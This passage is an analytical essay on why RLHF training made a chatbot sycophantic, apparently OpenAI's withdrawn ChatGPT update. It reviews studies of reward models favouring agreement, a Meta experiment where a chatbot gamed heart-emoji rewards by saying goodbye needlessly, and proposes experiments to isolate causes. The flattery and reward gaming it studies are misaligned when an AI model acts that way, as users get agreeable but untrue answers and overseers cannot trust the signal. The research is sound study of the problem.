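Studies of other models suggest how large these effects can be. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues used GPT-4 to compare 15,000 pairs of responses from an Anthropic preference dataset on 23 features, such as truthfulness, and then predicted the raters' choices from these features. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors, but no single feature changed a response's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points. The raters also favoured truthful responses.

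Further optimization had mixed effects on sycophancy. Sharma and colleagues used the reward model behind Claude 2 for best-of-n sampling, with n up to 32, and found that responses less often gave wrong answers the user had suggested or repeated the user's mistakes. During Claude 2's reinforcement learning, however, repeating mistakes became more common, as did biased feedback on work that the user liked or disliked. The starting models and prompts differed, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the training method. Claude 2 was already sycophantic when reinforcement learning began, which suggests that earlier training contributed.

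Sharma and colleagues also changed the reward while keeping n fixed. They told a model to be sycophantic and sampled 4,096 responses to each of a set of common misconceptions. On the hardest misconceptions, Claude 2's reward model selected a sycophantic response about 75% of the time. An ideal scorer that always preferred truthful responses reduced this to about 25%. The reward therefore accounted for about two-thirds of the sycophancy that remained after selection. For the other third, the model had presumably written no truthful response.

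*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) found that human raters' bias toward agreeable responses varies greatly between datasets. It examined three datasets and separated appropriate from inappropriate agreement. Raters chose the more agreeable response more often, but only by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points. The gap was often largest where agreement was appropriate. For mistaken moral or interpersonal claims, however, it was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, where ordinary users vote on chatbots' answers, and −2.3 points in Community Alignment, which samples annotators from five countries. Chatbot Arena is probably the closer comparison to ChatGPT's thumbs ratings.

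Bhattacharjee and colleagues also tested how training enlarges a bias in the reward. They trained a small Llama model against an automated judge, once telling the judge to reward a value such as supportiveness and once telling it to reward the opposite. After 10 training steps, the model trained for the value agreed inappropriately 0.34 percentage points more often than the model trained for its opposite. The gap grew to 1.66 points after 500 steps and 2.95 after 1,000. This is good evidence of amplification, because the instructions created the difference and further training increased it. But the researchers had picked 20 values that were likely to encourage sycophancy, and randomly chosen values produced gaps in both directions.

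*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment at Meta that is closer to OpenAI's update. Meta trained a reward model to predict when users of its chatbot would react to a response with a heart emoji. It then trained three versions of the chatbot with different weights on this reward and the same weights on helpfulness and safety.

| Weight on hearts | Change in users' heart reactions | Change in helpfulness score | Responses containing "bye" |
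|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | Baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Users often give hearts at the end of a conversation, and the version with the highest weight on hearts began saying goodbye for no reason. Han and colleagues saw this obvious exploitation only at that weight, which fits the idea that the signal is useful in small amounts. Users did give more hearts, so the reward model had generalized well enough to predict their reactions. As with OpenAI's A/B test, this suggests that the main problem was what the reactions measured. But the experiment cannot separate a bad mix of rewards from excessive pressure, because raising the weight both changes the mix and trains the model harder to earn hearts.

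### Five experiments that would separate the sources

OpenAI could run five experiments to narrow down the cause of the failure. For each one, the table lists an informative result, the source of error it would suggest, and another source that could produce the same result.

| Experiment | Informative result | Suggested source | Could also be |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vary the amount of training with the rewards fixed | Flattery stays low at first and rises later | Optimization pressure | Generalization error |
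| Replace the thumbs reward and train to the same KL divergence | Flattery disappears | Specification error | Label or generalization error |
| Have users rate the updated model's responses, then retrain the reward model and the policy | Flattery disappears | Generalization error | Too few labels originally |
| Have slower or more expert raters recheck the ratings | They reverse many thumbs-ups | Label error | Specification error |
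| Compare the ratings with the Model Spec | Users often reward what it discourages | Specification error | Label error |

If flattery increases from the start of training, the rewards probably favoured it all along, either because they were badly mixed or because the ratings were biased. Shapira and colleagues prove that weak optimization increases sycophancy when responses that agree with the user score higher on average than responses that correct the user, and reduces it when they score lower. In their tests, best-of-n sampling increased sycophancy on prompts where agreeing responses scored higher and reduced it on the others.

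A late rise in flattery is harder to interpret. Suppose half of the reference policy's answers are flattering and the rest are honest. The reward model gives every honest answer 0, 99% of the flattering ones −1, and the other 1% of them 3. The best policy flatters 36% of the time if the KL penalty β is 1, and 81% of the time if β is 0.5. Only β changed, but the rise also depends on the few flattering answers that the reward model overrates, so generalization error could explain it too.

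Replacing the thumbs reward would show whether it contributed to the failure, but not what was wrong with it. OpenAI could investigate that with two separate tests, one that lowers the weight of the ratings without changing them and one that corrects the ratings at their original weight. Either repair might work, and as in the earlier example of false reassurances, their separate gains need not sum to the gain from making both.

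If flattery remained without the thumbs reward, the cause could be the primary reward, earlier training or memory. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a matching user profile just before the question increased inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 percentage points across 14 models, without further training. OpenAI says memory sometimes makes sycophancy worse, but says it has no evidence that memory does so broadly.

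Relabelling helped in the earlier experiment on iterated RLHF, but it might fail with ChatGPT's users, who seemed to like the updated model and could give its flattery a thumbs-up again. Such a failure would point to label or specification error.

It would help to do the recheck by asking the same users to rate their conversations again a week later, because experts may differ from users in their values as well as in their time and knowledge. If users change their minds, that would be evidence of label error. If they still approve of the flattery, the mistake was probably rewarding their approval. But extra time may not be enough for factual questions. Sharma and colleagues found that crowd workers without internet access became less reliable at preferring the truth as misconceptions got harder, even though the workers were not the users who held them.

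Comparing ratings with a written rule works best when raters have instructions. Users who click a thumbs button get no detailed instructions, so a rating that conflicts with the Model Spec could be either label error or specification error.

### What OpenAI has published

OpenAI reported none of these five experiments in either account. It called its explanation an early assessment and gave no reward weights, KL divergence, training length or results from earlier points in training.

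OpenAI tested the changes separately before combining them, which was the closest it came to replacing the reward. The results were good, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, so they do not show whether any single change made the model more sycophantic. Withdrawing the update did not show this either, because it reversed all the changes at once. The expert testers judged the finished model, so their comments do not count as a recheck of users' ratings.

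OpenAI said it would change how it collects and uses feedback to give more weight to long-term satisfaction, which could address either specification or label error. It also promised to test for sycophancy before release and to let concerns about behaviour block a launch. Those checks could catch a sycophantic model whatever the cause. OpenAI did not mention training for less time.

The published record therefore supports attributing the failure to specification error in the mix of rewards, and users' preference for agreement probably contributed. The record does not show whether less training on the same rewards would have produced an acceptable model.
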